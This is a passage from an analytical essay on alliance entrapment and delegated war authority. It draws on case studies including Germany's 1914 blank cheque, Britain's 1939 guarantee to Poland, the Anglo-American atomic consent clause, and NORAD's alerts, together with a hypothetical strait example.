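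Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, argues that Beckley's method hides much of the problem because it counts a conflict as entanglement only if the alliance pulled the United States away from its national interest. But leaders can come to see their reputation with allies as a national interest. American planners argued for fighting in Vietnam partly to keep the trust of Japan and NATO, even though the NATO allies wanted the United States to stay out. Beckley calls this "self-entrapment", while Lind thinks it is one of the usual ways alliances entangle countries.

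She also points out that Beckley scrutinised the 18 suspicious disputes but left the other 170 largely unexamined. The Korean War is among the 170, although the National Security Council warned in 1950 that failing to act would gravely weaken America's alliances. The data also omit wars that an ally fought and the United States avoided, which would support Beckley's view that a major power can stay out.

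I think Lind is right about reputation. It matters especially for a government considering a formal grant of authority, because the grant would publicly stake its reputation. The count of disputes also treats a brief naval confrontation and Vietnam as one dispute each, though Vietnam accounts for more than half of the American military deaths in wars between 1948 and 2010. Priebe and colleagues found no American case of entrapment in war, but they conclude that entanglement contributed to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya.

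The absence of entrapment is only partly reassuring. Suppose American allies had 30 real opportunities to entrap the United States (an invented number) and none of them did. If the chance of entrapment had been 5 percent each time, a clean record would still occur about one time in five, since 0.95³⁰ is 0.21. At 10 percent, it would occur about one time in 24. Such a record rules out frequent entrapment, but a 5 percent chance is still serious when the loss is permanent. The actual record also comes from allies that had no authority to start an American response.

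### Terms, selection and moral hazard

Studies of many countries let researchers compare different kinds of alliance promises. In *Unpacking Alliances*, Benson (2012) separates deterrent alliances from compellent ones, in which members promise to help force a change on an outsider. Using data from 1816 to 2000, he finds that unconditional compellent alliances, a minority of all alliances, are associated with a 249 percent increase in the likelihood of conflict when the possible initiator is a member. Conditional compellent alliances show no discernible relationship with conflict.

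Benson (2013) tests for moral hazard in deterrent alliances and finds it among leaders who want to change the existing order when their ally's promise is unconditional. Germany's unconditional backing of Austria-Hungary in July 1914 is the famous example.

An increase of 249 percent makes conflict about 3.5 times as likely, more than the tripling that cancelled the admiral's advantage in the strait example. The 249 percent figure comes from a very different kind of agreement, so the comparison shows only that an effect of that size would matter.

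The association may also run the other way, because states that expect to fight have more reason to seek an unconditional promise. Selection could instead make alliances look safer than they are. Priebe and colleagues report that the United States did ally with states it thought might entrap it, but tried to reduce the risk through conditional terms. A low rate of entrapment under cautious terms is weak evidence about the rate under looser ones. In *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo surveyed South Koreans and found that an ally's unreliability made them want less military integration with it. If governments feel the same way, they will form the deepest arrangements with partners they already trust, and the record will make those arrangements look better than they would be with other partners.

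Johnson and Wolford (2022) offer a more encouraging finding about disputes that have already begun. In *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, they use a game-theoretic model and data on disputes against members of defensive alliances to examine whether a promise of support encourages escalation. They argue that in many cases it doesn't, because the factors that make an alliance look unreliable, and so provoke a challenge, also lead its members to make concessions rather than risk war. This is less reassuring about delegation than about ordinary alliances. If Tessen could order Orland's minelayers into action, it would have much less reason to doubt Orland's support, and so less reason to compromise.

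### Israel's decision and the American strikes on Iran in 2026

Beckley asked about formal alliances. Armbruster and Friedman (2022), in *Who is an ally, and why does it matter?*, argue that "quasi-allies", countries the United States supports without a treaty obligation to defend them, also entangle it and create moral hazard. The United States has no mutual defence treaty with Israel, and the war the two countries began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has revived the argument over entrapment.

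Two days after the first strikes, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that "we knew that there was going to be an Israeli action". He said Iran would have responded by attacking American forces, and that the United States would have suffered more casualties if it had waited (Reuters, *Rubio says planned Israeli action against Iran prompted US strikes*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson also said Israel was determined to act with or without American support (Fortune, 2026). On this account, Israel's decision influenced at least the timing of the American decision.

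President Trump rejected that account the next day. "If anything, I might have forced Israel's hand," he said (Jewish Insider, *Trump, Rubio push back on narrative*, 2026). Rubio then said that Israel's plans affected the timing and explained why the operation was joint, but did not affect the American intention to act. He had already told reporters in his first briefing that the operation "had to happen no matter what". Trump said he made the decision after talks with Iran in Geneva failed (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Did Israel force Trump into war with Iran?*, 2026). Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also denied dragging Trump into the war.

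All of these statements served a purpose. The administration had not sought approval from Congress and needed to show an imminent threat. Rubio told ABC News and other outlets that the expected Iranian retaliation was such a threat (*Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack*, 2026). Trump faced supporters who were angry at the idea that Israel had led him into a war.

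Reporting on the preceding months supports parts of both accounts. *Krieg gegen den Iran*, an article by the Swiss broadcaster SRF that draws on American news reports, reports that Netanyahu pressed Trump from December to attack Iran again and ordered his generals to plan an attack without the United States for some time between April and June. If that is accurate, Israel was seriously preparing to act alone, but the joint war began at least a month before the planned window. The plans could have changed during the close coordination that followed, so this doesn't settle who set the date.

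The legal documents also don't settle which government pushed harder for the war. A State Department statement of 21 April, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), describes the United States as fighting "at the request of" Israel, in collective self-defence of Israel and in its own self-defence. A state that claims to be defending another normally needs a request from it, so lawyers would have included one either way. Just Security published a critique calling the statement's legal argument unpersuasive.

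By August, influence seemed to run mostly from the United States to Israel. *Everything depends on Trump* (Crissy, 2026) reports that American jets struck Iran for several nights without Israel, and that Israel's government learned from a post by Trump that he had cancelled a major attack.

The public evidence supports the claim that Israel's plans affected when the first strikes happened, but it doesn't show that they determined whether the United States would fight. Israel had no delegated authority over American forces in either month. If Rubio's first account is right, Israel could still affect when those forces struck, because American troops were within Iran's reach and Iran would hold both countries responsible for an Israeli attack. A major power should therefore ask what a partner can already set off without delegated authority before considering what granting that authority would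 add.

### What to look for in a partner

The ally principle is hard to apply directly because goals are hard to observe and governments misstate them. Exposure to the harm is easier to check. Orland can list what each country would lose if the strait stayed open during an attack and if it were closed needlessly. A partner that suffers from only one of these errors will neglect the other. The militias at Tora Bora would have lost little if bin Laden escaped, and they had good reason to avoid a dangerous assault. Elias's finding that an acute enemy threat makes cooperation more likely also suggests that exposure matters, although her figures on free-riding show that a partner with much to lose may still leave the work to someone else.

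A partner has to be competent at the particular task it is given. The Frontier Corps could not have sealed a mountain border in winter, even with good intentions. Orland could learn a good deal by holding unannounced exercises at night and measuring how long Tessen's crews take to tell a warship from a fishing boat. The exercises should include the crews who would be on watch in an emergency, since they may be less able than the officers who negotiate the agreement.

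The evidence for domestic stability is thinner, because none of these studies isolates its effect on a formal grant of authority. The main argument for it is that a partner's bias could change after an election. Stability also includes the cabinet's control over its navy.

A partner should also have something to lose by misusing the grant, and Orland must be willing to take it away. Many of the patrons in Elias's wars lacked this leverage because they couldn't punish their allies without undermining their own war effort. Orland could make part of its aid to Tessen depend on an audit of every alarm, as long as suspending the aid wouldn't disable the watch station. It also helps if the partner has a record of keeping agreements. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* observes that an unreliable ally brings the full risk of entrapment but a smaller benefit, because it is more likely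 to abandon its partner.

These qualities can conflict. The state nearest the danger is often the most exposed, but its location may also make it too valuable to punish. Tessen lies on the strait, so Orland can't replace it with an ally elsewhere. If Tessen is competent and badly exposed but too important for Orland to penalise, Orland should offer a narrower grant of authority, with a trigger that both sides can check.

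## Writing the terms: who judges that the moment to act has come

Great powers have sometimes promised to fight without setting a trigger that both sides could check. Germany did so for Austria-Hungary in July 1914, and Britain came close to doing so for Poland in March 1939. Neither partner could give orders to the great power's army, but once Austria-Hungary or Poland decided that it had to use force, Germany or Britain would have to go to war or break its promise. Orland would be in the same position if it promised to close the strait on Tessen's declaration.

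### Germany's assurance to Austria-Hungary

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Ministers in Vienna blamed Serbia and wanted to punish it, but Russia might come to Serbia's defence. Austria-Hungary's 1879 alliance with Germany had a fairly clear trigger, requiring each to help the other if Russia attacked. It did not oblige Germany to back an Austrian attack on Serbia, so Vienna asked Germany for support beyond the treaty's terms.

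According to *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary* (Mulligan, 2015), the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador on 5 July 1914 that Germany would support whatever measures Vienna took against Serbia. The next day he repeated the promise in a telegram to his ambassador in Vienna (reproduced in Project Rastko's *Germany's 'Blank Cheque' to Austria-Hungary, 6 July 1914*). He wrote that Kaiser Wilhelm II could not interfere in the dispute with Serbia, "as it is a matter not within his competence", but would "faithfully stand by Austria-Hungary". The two statements left the choice of action to Vienna and committed Germany to the consequences. Bethmann Hollweg set no limit on what Vienna could demand of Serbia, did not ask to see the demands first and set no deadline for action.

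The Kaiser had already objected to anything that looked like a condition. When his ambassador reported on 30 June having quietly warned the Austrians against hasty measures, Wilhelm wrote in the margin "Who has authorised that?" and "It is for Austria alone to decide". These notes are in *Kaiser Wilhelm on Austria's Ultimatum, July 1914*, a collection of the ambassador's telegrams. The assurance strengthened the war party in Vienna. Otte's *July Crisis* (2014) describes how it hardened senior officials' attitude and left diplomacy as their least favoured option.

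Mulligan lists several mistaken assumptions behind the promise. German leaders thought that Austria-Hungary would strike at once and present Europe with an accomplished fact. They also thought that Russia was not ready for a general war, and that the Tsar would not defend a state suspected of sheltering the killers of an archduke. But Vienna waited, because the French president was about to visit Russia and the Austrians did not want the two allies to settle their response in person. Vienna delivered its ultimatum on 23 July, gave Serbia 48 hours to answer and declared war on 28 July, more than three weeks after the German assurance. If the assurance had lapsed after two weeks, German leaders would have had to decide again after the chance of a quick strike had passed but before the ultimatum went out.

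They had second thoughts only after Serbia replied. The Serbs accepted most of the demands, and their answer reached Berlin on the evening of 27 July. The Kaiser read it the next morning and apparently remarked that it removed any reason for war. Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* describes him as the last person anyone would have expected to object. He proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, just across the border, and stop there while it negotiated, a plan that became known as the "halt in Belgrade". Austria-Hungary declared war the same day.

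Bethmann Hollweg sent the proposal to Vienna that night, but he told his ambassador to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria-Hungary back. In the early hours of 30 July he warned more bluntly that Germany would not let Vienna drag it into a world war while ignoring its advice. Later that day the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged the Austrians to mobilise against Russia, and Vienna did not halt.

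Only Berlin could order the German army to mobilise, so Germany could still have refused to fight. But German leaders had not reserved a right to object at any particular stage. Any refusal would have looked like desertion, and it would have come after their partner had started a war relying on their promise.

### Failed delegation or complicity

Some historians think that Germany never lost control, and that its leaders wanted a confrontation and were glad to let Vienna start it. There is good evidence for part of this. Arthur Zimmermann, the deputy head of the German foreign ministry, told an Austrian envoy in early July that immediate intervention against Serbia was the "best solution", as Mental Floss recounts in *Germany Gives Austria-Hungary a "Blank Check"*. On 14 July the German ambassador in Vienna reported that the Austrians had written the ultimatum so that Serbia could hardly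 accept it, and the Kaiser underlined that sentence twice. Mental Floss also quotes a telegram from the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Berlin about the British proposals for mediation in late July. He reported that the German foreign secretary had told him in confidence that Germany opposed the proposals and was passing them on only to satisfy London. This is weaker evidence than the Kaiser's own notes because it is one diplomat's report of a private conversation.

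Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, takes a position between the two, arguing that Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk. In 1918 Bethmann Hollweg himself described "a policy of utmost risk", which he said Germany's isolation and the decline of Austria-Hungary had forced on him. He had a motive to make his choices look unavoidable, but Mulligan's account is similar. In early July the chancellor thought that a general war was unlikely and that, if one had to come, it would be better in 1914 than a few years later.

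If Germany simply delegated badly, better terms could have helped, such as a duty to show Berlin the ultimatum. If it was complicit, terms would have made no difference, because Berlin would have waived them. In that case, other governments should read an unconditional promise as evidence of what the major power itself wants. If Bethmann Hollweg was gambling, the two governments agreed in early July but disagreed by the end of the month, because Berlin had come to see general war as likely while Vienna still wanted to punish Serbia. The bias grew because the major power, rather than the partner, changed its mind, and an agreed point of review would have been most useful in that situation.

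The marginal notes rule out the idea that Vienna deceived Berlin about its plans for Serbia. They don't show that the Kaiser wanted to fight Russia, and his reaction to the Serbian reply is hard to explain if he did. The reading that best fits the documents is that Berlin took a calculated risk. On that reading, July 1914 is poor evidence that partners mislead their protectors, but it shows that a late warning can achieve little after an unconditional promise.

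### Britain's guarantee to Poland

Germany occupied the Czech lands on 15 March 1939. Reports then reached London that Hitler would move next against Poland, the Netherlands or Romania, but British officials had passed on a false alarm in January and were wary of another. *What's the context?* (2019), by the Foreign Office's historians, explains that the Chiefs of Staff wanted Poland and France as allies if Britain had to fight Germany, and that France was willing to fight for Poland. On 31 March the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, announced in Parliament a guarantee to Poland that had no precedent in British foreign policy. RealClearHistory's *Britain's Fatal Polish Guarantee* (2012) notes that William Strang, a Foreign Office official, later described it as the reason Britain went to war.

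Chamberlain's promise depended on two tests, which ibiblio's *The Western Guarantee of Polish Independence, March 31, 1939* gives in full. First, an action had to have "clearly threatened Polish independence", though Chamberlain did not say who would judge whether it had. Second, it had to be one "which the Polish Government accordingly considered it vital to resist with their national forces", so Warsaw would judge whether that test was met. If both were met, Britain would feel bound to give Poland "all support in their power" at once. The requirement that Poland use its own forces was a safeguard, since a government that has to send its own soldiers first is unlikely to declare an emergency lightly.

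Duff Cooper, who had resigned from the cabinet over the Munich agreement of 1938, thought that this gave away far too much. He complained in his diary, as quoted by Vance (2009), that Britain had never before left to "one of the smaller powers the decision whether or not Britain goes to war". Vance was writing a polemic against the guarantee, and the wording should be checked against the edition of the diary by Cooper's son, John Julius Norwich (Orion Books).

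Chamberlain believed he had kept the decision. He said privately that the promise concerned Poland's independence, not its boundaries, and that "it is we who will judge" whether that independence was threatened. Prażmowska's *Britain, Poland and the Eastern Front, 1939* quotes this remark and concludes that he meant the guarantee as a warning to Germany more than a commitment to defend Poland.

This reservation soon became public. On 1 April *The Times* published a leading article that stressed how limited the promise was. Its writer, A. L. Kennedy, had based it on a talk with Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office. The Polish ambassador complained the same day that the wording of Chamberlain's statement could weaken Poland's position against Germany. In his journal, published in *The Times and Appeasement*, Kennedy recorded a "great row" over the article, but he thought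 the worst blunder of all was to let people read more into a guarantee than its author intended.

A newspaper analysis of 3 April 1939, archived in Papers Past, pointed out that unstated reservations would be useless in a crisis because war would come too quickly for anyone to weigh them. Danzig, a largely German city under League of Nations protection where Poland had rights to the port, shows the problem. Suppose local Nazis had declared it part of Germany and Poland had sent in troops. Chamberlain could have replied that Polish independence was not in danger, but his partner would already have been fighting Germany. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had kept some of the formal authority but given away much of the real authority.

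Britain had also given away its bargaining power. The Auckland Star's *Danzig Parleys Not Ruled Out* (1939) reported that the assurance placed no matching obligation on Poland. When the Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, came to London a few days later, Chamberlain hoped to persuade him to join a wider front with Romania and other states. Beck offered to help Britain if Germany attacked it or certain western countries, but he would not commit Poland to Romania. According to Prażmowska, he also brushed aside questions about Germany's demands over Danzig and assured his hosts that he could reach an agreement, so the government with the right to judge the threat was concealing how serious it was.

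### Lost control or weak credibility

Historians disagree about what was wrong with Britain's guarantee to Poland. Critics such as Vance, who compares it with the blank cheque of 1914, argue that Britain lost control of its own decision to go to war. Alan Bullock's account of the last weeks of peace, in The Spectator (1954), lends this some support, although Bullock defends British policy. Because Hitler was trying to separate Britain from Poland, British diplomats avoided anything that might cast doubt on their resolve, which left them little freedom to press the Poles for concessions.

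Prażmowska emphasises how little force stood behind the promise. The British and French planned in detail for war in the west but avoided the question of how to fight in the east. She also notes that Polish bonds rose the day after the announcement, and infers that investors did not expect war, though they may equally have thought that the guarantee would work. The evidence of doubt in Berlin is stronger. *Diplomatic countdown to war* (2019), by the Foreign Office's historians, reports that on 2 September, a day after German troops entered Poland, Germany's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, still doubted that Britain would act.

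A simple calculation, with invented numbers, separates the two complaints. Suppose an attacker gains 10 by conquering its neighbour if the guarantor stays out and loses 20 if the guarantor fights. If p is the chance that the guarantor fights, attacking pays when

10(1 − p) > 20p

which means when p is below 1/3. Now suppose that the guarantor would declare war but do little fighting, so that the attacker would lose only 2. Attacking then pays unless p is above 5/6. A clearer trigger can raise p, but it can't make the guarantor's army any more dangerous. Duff Cooper's complaint is about something else again, which is the chance that the guarantor ends up in a war it would not have chosen.

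That last danger was real, but it is hard to find in what happened. Prażmowska's *Poland's foreign policy* warns against overestimating the guarantee's effect on Polish conduct, and Poland had refused German demands before receiving it. The war also began with a full invasion, which met both of Chamberlain's tests no matter who judged. Britain kept some control over the timing. Chamberlain had promised support "at once", but Germany attacked at 4:45 on the morning of 1 September and Britain's final deadline expired about 54 hours later, at 11:00 on 3 September. The British government spent part of that time coordinating with France and discussing an Italian offer to host a conference. Weak credibility therefore explains more of the outcome than loss of control, which would have mattered most in a crisis over Danzig that stopped short of invasion. Neither flaw was decisive if Bullock is right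 that Hitler had already made up his mind.

There was also a case for giving up control on purpose. Cadogan thought the guarantee set up a "signpost" for Chamberlain that would spare him agonising doubts if Germany attacked. In August, Chamberlain wrote to Hitler that there must be "no such tragic misunderstanding" of Britain's position as some people believed had occurred in 1914 (*The British War Blue Book*, ibiblio). A promise deters partly because it leaves the government that makes it little room to reconsider, so Chamberlain could not get the full deterrent effect while still judging for himself whether the moment to act had come.

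### The choices a drafter has

An objective trigger, such as troops crossing a frontier, limits how much the partner's opinion matters, but it also lets the adversary plan to stay just short of it. In the strait example, leaving the closure to Tessen's admiral produced expected harm of 3.5 units a year. If the treaty instead requires a closure whenever ten warships pass the outer buoy, and ten warships pass harmlessly once in 20 years, needless closures add 0.25 units a year. Every 10% of attacks that the rule misses adds 1 unit. The rule therefore produces less expected harm than the admiral if it misses fewer than about a third of attacks. But the hostile commander can read the treaty and send nine ships. If the rule then misses half of all attacks, expected harm rises to 5.25 units a year, and Orland would have done better to leave the decision to the admiral.

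The partner may also be able to cause the triggering event. Tessen could harass the hostile fleet until ten ships came through. An objective trigger therefore needs an exception for provocation, but an attacker could then falsely claim to have been provoked, as Hitler did on 1 September 1939 when he said he was answering Polish attacks. Neutral observers on the frontier, or officers from the guaranteeing state, would make such a lie harder to sustain.

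Drafters also have to settle which adversaries, places and kinds of help the promise covers. Bethmann Hollweg left entirely open what measures Austria might take. Chamberlain's guarantee to Poland did not name Germany, so on a plain reading it also covered an attack by the Soviet Union, which invaded eastern Poland on 17 September 1939. By then Britain and Poland had replaced the guarantee with a treaty, signed on 25 August, and a secret protocol limited the duty to fight to an attack by Germany. If any other European power attacked, the two governments only had to consult. Britain did not declare war on the Soviet Union. A secret limit protects the major power, but the partner's public may still expect help that will not come.

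Prior consultation would have helped in both cases. The terms could have required Vienna to submit its ultimatum to Berlin, and Beck to disclose Germany's demands. A duty to consult is weaker than a right of consent, and it needs a time limit so that the partner isn't still waiting for a reply when the attack arrives. Orland might agree that Tessen must share its radar data and wait 20 minutes for a reply before a declaration takes effect. That delay is small compared with the four hours a fleet would need to cross the strait.

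An expiry date forces the major power to decide again while it still has a choice. Chamberlain's interim statement applied only while he consulted other governments, but he gave no date for the consultations to end. But an adversary can wait for a public date to pass. Orland could reduce this problem by renewing the promise well before it lapses, or by having it expire after an event the hostile power doesn't control, such as an election in Tessen.

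The treaty of August 1939 was to last five years, after which either side could leave on six months' notice. Those terms did not let Britain take its authority back in time, but it accepted them because a promise it could drop in a week would have deterred nobody. A workable compromise is to allow withdrawal on short notice in quiet periods and forbid it once the trigger has occurred. In 1914, Germany instead needed a stated right to withhold support from a particular ultimatum without leaving the alliance.

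### Two ways to rewrite the 1939 sentence

Chamberlain could have used an objective trigger:

> If German armed forces enter Poland and Polish forces fight them, Britain will declare war on Germany within 24 hours, unless Poland attacked first. This promise runs until 31 March 1940. Britain may end it on 30 days' notice, but not after German forces have entered.

Or he could have announced in public what he believed in private:

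> If Germany endangers Poland's independence by any means, and Poland decides to fight after consulting Britain and telling it all of Germany's demands, Britain will give whatever help it can, provided the British government agrees that the danger is real.

| Event | Chamberlain's sentence | Objective trigger | British judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany invades and Poland fights | Britain must help | Britain must declare war within a day | Britain must help once it agrees about the danger |
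| Local Nazis hand Danzig to Germany and Poland sends in troops | Britain must help if Poland thinks it vital, unless London denies the threat | No duty unless German forces enter Poland | London decides |
| Polish forces attack first and Germany invades | Britain probably must help | No duty | London decides |
| Germany threatens to bomb Warsaw and Poland gives in | No duty | No duty | No duty |

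The objective version is the stronger deterrent against invasion. Hitler would have had less reason to hope for another conference, and Poland could not have brought Britain into a war by fighting over Danzig. But Hitler would also have learned that he could probably take Danzig without fighting Britain. This version also protects Poland's existing borders, which Chamberlain had wanted to avoid. The Independent's *Chamberlain's motives for standing by Poland* argues that he chose the word "independence" so that Germany could still gain territory by agreement.

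The second version covers Danzig and keeps the decision in London. It would have deterred Hitler less, because he would have needed to convince only the British cabinet that Poland's independence was safe. It might also have pushed Poland towards a settlement with Germany, which the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, feared would free Hitler to attack in the west. Chamberlain's sentence was a compromise between the two aims, and its ambiguity let London and Warsaw each believe the decision was theirs.

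The August treaty required each country to help if a European power attacked the other, or if the other considered it vital to resist a lesser threat with its armed forces. The secret protocol named Danzig as a case of the second kind, so Britain gave Poland more authority over the most disputed question than Chamberlain had claimed to give in March. Hitler had ordered the invasion for 26 August but called it off the evening before, after learning of the treaty and of Italy's refusal to fight. He attacked six days later than planned. Because both reports reached him on the same day, nobody can say how much of the delay was due to the treaty.

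## Requiring the partner's consent before acting

A consent right only lets a partner block an action. Because that power seems limited, a government may grant it to an ally it would never allow to initiate action. Germany in 1914 and Britain in 1939 gave their partners more power than this by promising to fight if the partner decided it had to fight. Consent rights typically fail through inaction, when the danger arrives and the partner refuses or doesn't answer.

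Whether to accept that risk depends on whether acting needlessly does more harm than failing to act when necessary. Suppose the Orland officer at the strait must get Tessen's agreement before closing it. His needless closures did 0.5 units of harm a year, so a veto could prevent at most that much. His closures during real attacks prevent 8 units of harm a year, so if Tessen blocked one in 16 of those, the veto would do as much harm as good. A veto can do more good than harm for a weapon whose use might itself be the catastrophe.

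### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work on an atomic bomb. In the second article of the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) they promised that "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent". Formally each country could block the other, but in practice Britain had a veto over an American weapon because the large plants were in the United States.

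The article set no procedure for requesting consent, no deadline for answering and no expiry date. The preamble referred to safety "in the present War", which left room to argue that the whole arrangement applied only in wartime. A year later, however, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), under which full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it.

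On 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee, the American, British and Canadian body that supervised the project, that the British government agreed to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records this in two short paragraphs. Wilson added that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with President Truman in Berlin. The committee took note and went on to consider how much to tell Stalin.

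Wilson gave consent 12 days before the first atomic bomb test and 33 days before the attack on Hiroshima. He named no city, date or number of bombs, so Washington did not have to ask again before Nagasaki. London and Washington agreed easily because both were at war with Japan, Japan had no atomic bomb to retaliate with, and Roosevelt and Churchill had already written in 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. The clause had not yet been tested by a disagreement between the two governments.

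### Why Washington wanted the clause gone

By 1947 the likely enemy was the Soviet Union, and Britain was much closer to it than the United States was. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told two senators that November that Britain had wanted the clause partly because it feared reprisals if America used the bomb in a European war. The change of enemy made the veto more valuable to Britain and more of a constraint on the United States.

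Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper wanted the provision abolished. Roosevelt had agreed to it in secret and without the Senate, and the officials who inherited it were unsure what it contained. Forrestal wrote that the United States needed Canada's consent as well as Britain's, although the text gives Canada no such right. *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), a draft of Lovett's testimony to Congress, described clauses that "appeared to bind this country to consult" Britain rather than obtain its consent.

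The United States also wanted uranium. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain had stockpiled about 3,200 tons that it could not yet use, while American bomb production was short of it.

An earlier attempt to replace the agreement had failed. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes negotiations that ran from November 1945 until the following spring. Britain wanted help building its own plutonium reactors, but the Americans were reluctant to see such plants built in a country so exposed in a future war. American members also objected that the UN Charter would require them to register any new agreement, which would have made it public. Because the talks failed, the consent clause remained in force for more than two years after the war.

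### How the United States took its authority back

Washington had a great deal of leverage because Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan, the large American programme of aid to Europe. Vandenberg told Lovett that he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the talks failed. The State Department opposed an explicit trade. In its *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), Lovett argued that no British government could sell uranium for a sum too small to ease its financial crisis when the ore's political and security value to Britain was far greater.

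But the British knew about the pressure. When the talks opened on 10 December, Lovett told them he had brought the timetable forward to keep the subject out of the congressional debate on European recovery. He also proposed ending the wartime agreements, except for useful parts such as the joint purchase of ore, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947).

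The British delegates arrived with instructions from their cabinet not to ship any uranium. Midway through the talks they went home to consult, and returned ready to give up most of the stockpile. Lovett attributed the change to a frank explanation of how much the American bomb programme needed the ore. The records don't show how much the threat to their aid contributed, though Lovett had an obvious reason to leave it out of an account of good relations between allies.

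The committee recorded the result on 7 January 1948 as an agreed minute, which it called a "modus vivendi". Lovett's lawyers advised him that an informal, interim arrangement did not need Senate approval. The agreement ended the consent clause and gave the United States all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years, along with 250 tons already on the way to Britain.

Britain received much less. It kept its place on the Combined Policy Committee, which would continue to allocate raw materials, and it gained an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. The new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain presumably also escaped an article that had let the American president set the terms of its post-war commercial benefits. Lovett told Congress that the United States stood "to learn more than we give". He was trying to persuade sceptics, but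 Arneson later acknowledged in a memorandum for colleagues that the United States shared less than Britain would have liked, which supports Lovett's claim.

The United States therefore recovered its full authority with Britain's agreement. It could do so because Britain needed American money and could not physically stop an American bomber, and because there was no crisis under way in which Washington wanted to use the bomb and London objected. Even so, the final talks took four weeks and followed months of failure. If war had broken out in 1947, Truman would have had to obtain British consent or break Roosevelt's promise, so the grant did not meet the requirement that a major power be able to take authority back in time.

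### What Britain tried to recover

In late 1950, during the Korean War, Truman's answers at a press conference made newspapers think he was considering using the atomic bomb in China. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington. On 7 December Truman told him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better.

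The promise to consult stayed in the American record for one day. The papers accompanying *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (Jessup, 1950) include advice to Truman to make no commitment that restricted American action. On 8 December Lovett reminded him and his advisers how hard they had worked to get rid of the Quebec clause. An official then drafted two sentences for the joint communiqué, in which Truman said only that he hoped never to use the bomb and wished to keep Attlee informed. At the Americans' request, the British removed the promise from the copy of their minutes they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files.

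Britain had more success with a narrower claim to a say over American use of British bases. American bombers had begun arriving at British airfields in July 1948, six months after Britain gave up its veto. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill announced that using those bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision. This gave Britain no say over bombers flying from elsewhere, but it rested on Britain's ability to withhold the use of its territory, as did its later share in the control of American missiles based there. A major power can less easily take back a partner's right of consent over the partner's own territory than one over a weapon the partner has no physical control of.

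### Canada's delay in October 1962

The United States and Canada set up a joint air-defence command, now called NORAD, in 1957 and formalized it the next year. An American general commands it from Colorado with a Canadian deputy. Soviet bombers heading for American cities would have crossed Canada, so both countries benefited from running their radars and interceptors as one system. But the Canadian government kept the right to decide when its forces moved to a higher state of alert. The United States could raise the alert of its own forces without Canada's consent, so Canada could veto only part of the joint response.

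On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would blockade the island. NORAD asked Canada to match the American alert. The prime minister, John Diefenbaker, had heard about the missiles from an American envoy only about two hours before the broadcast, although the two governments had promised each other full consultation. He put off a decision until his cabinet could meet the next day, but his ministers failed to agree. Some, including the foreign minister, Howard Green, did not want Canada simply to follow Washington, and there was also concern that an alert would provoke Moscow. Diefenbaker approved it on 24 October, after American strategic bombers had moved to a still higher state of readiness.

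Douglas Harkness, the defence minister, quietly told the service chiefs to take most of the measures that an alert required, without declaring one. Canada's forces were therefore largely ready before the cabinet had agreed to ready them.

The formal delay did little damage, partly because of luck. No attack came, and a more obedient minister would have left the interceptors at normal readiness for two days, when Soviet bombers needed only hours to arrive. Harkness's action also undermined Canada's consent right. Diefenbaker held the formal authority, but officers who worked beside Americans every day and a minister who agreed with them held much of the real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. A cabinet would have needed firmer control over its own forces for its refusal to be effective.

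Washington contributed to the delay by treating consultation as a courtesy. It had spent about a week studying the missiles and choosing a response, then expected Canada to agree within hours to measures Canada had not helped plan. Diefenbaker might have hesitated anyway, since he distrusted Kennedy. But if he had seen the photographs some days earlier, his cabinet could have argued the matter before the alert rather than during it.

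### 11 September 2001 and the Yukon

NORAD handled later emergencies with much less friction. When hijackers attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001, a Canadian general, Rick Findley, was directing the staff in its operations centre in Colorado. Nobody needed Ottawa's consent to send up American fighters, so removing a partner's veto would not have saved any time. The slow decision that morning was an American one, about whether to let pilots shoot down hijacked airliners. The 9/11 Commission concluded in its 2004 report that Vice President Dick Cheney had probably authorised this only after the fourth and last airliner had crashed.

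Later that day, a Korean Air jet bound for Alaska wrongly signalled that it had been hijacked, and American fighters escorted it towards Whitehorse, in the Yukon. The jet landed safely, but Jean Chrétien, the Canadian prime minister, later said that he had given authority in principle to shoot it down if necessary. By agreeing in advance, subject to a condition, he kept the decision over Canadian airspace and made it less likely that the military would be waiting for an answer as the plane approached a city.

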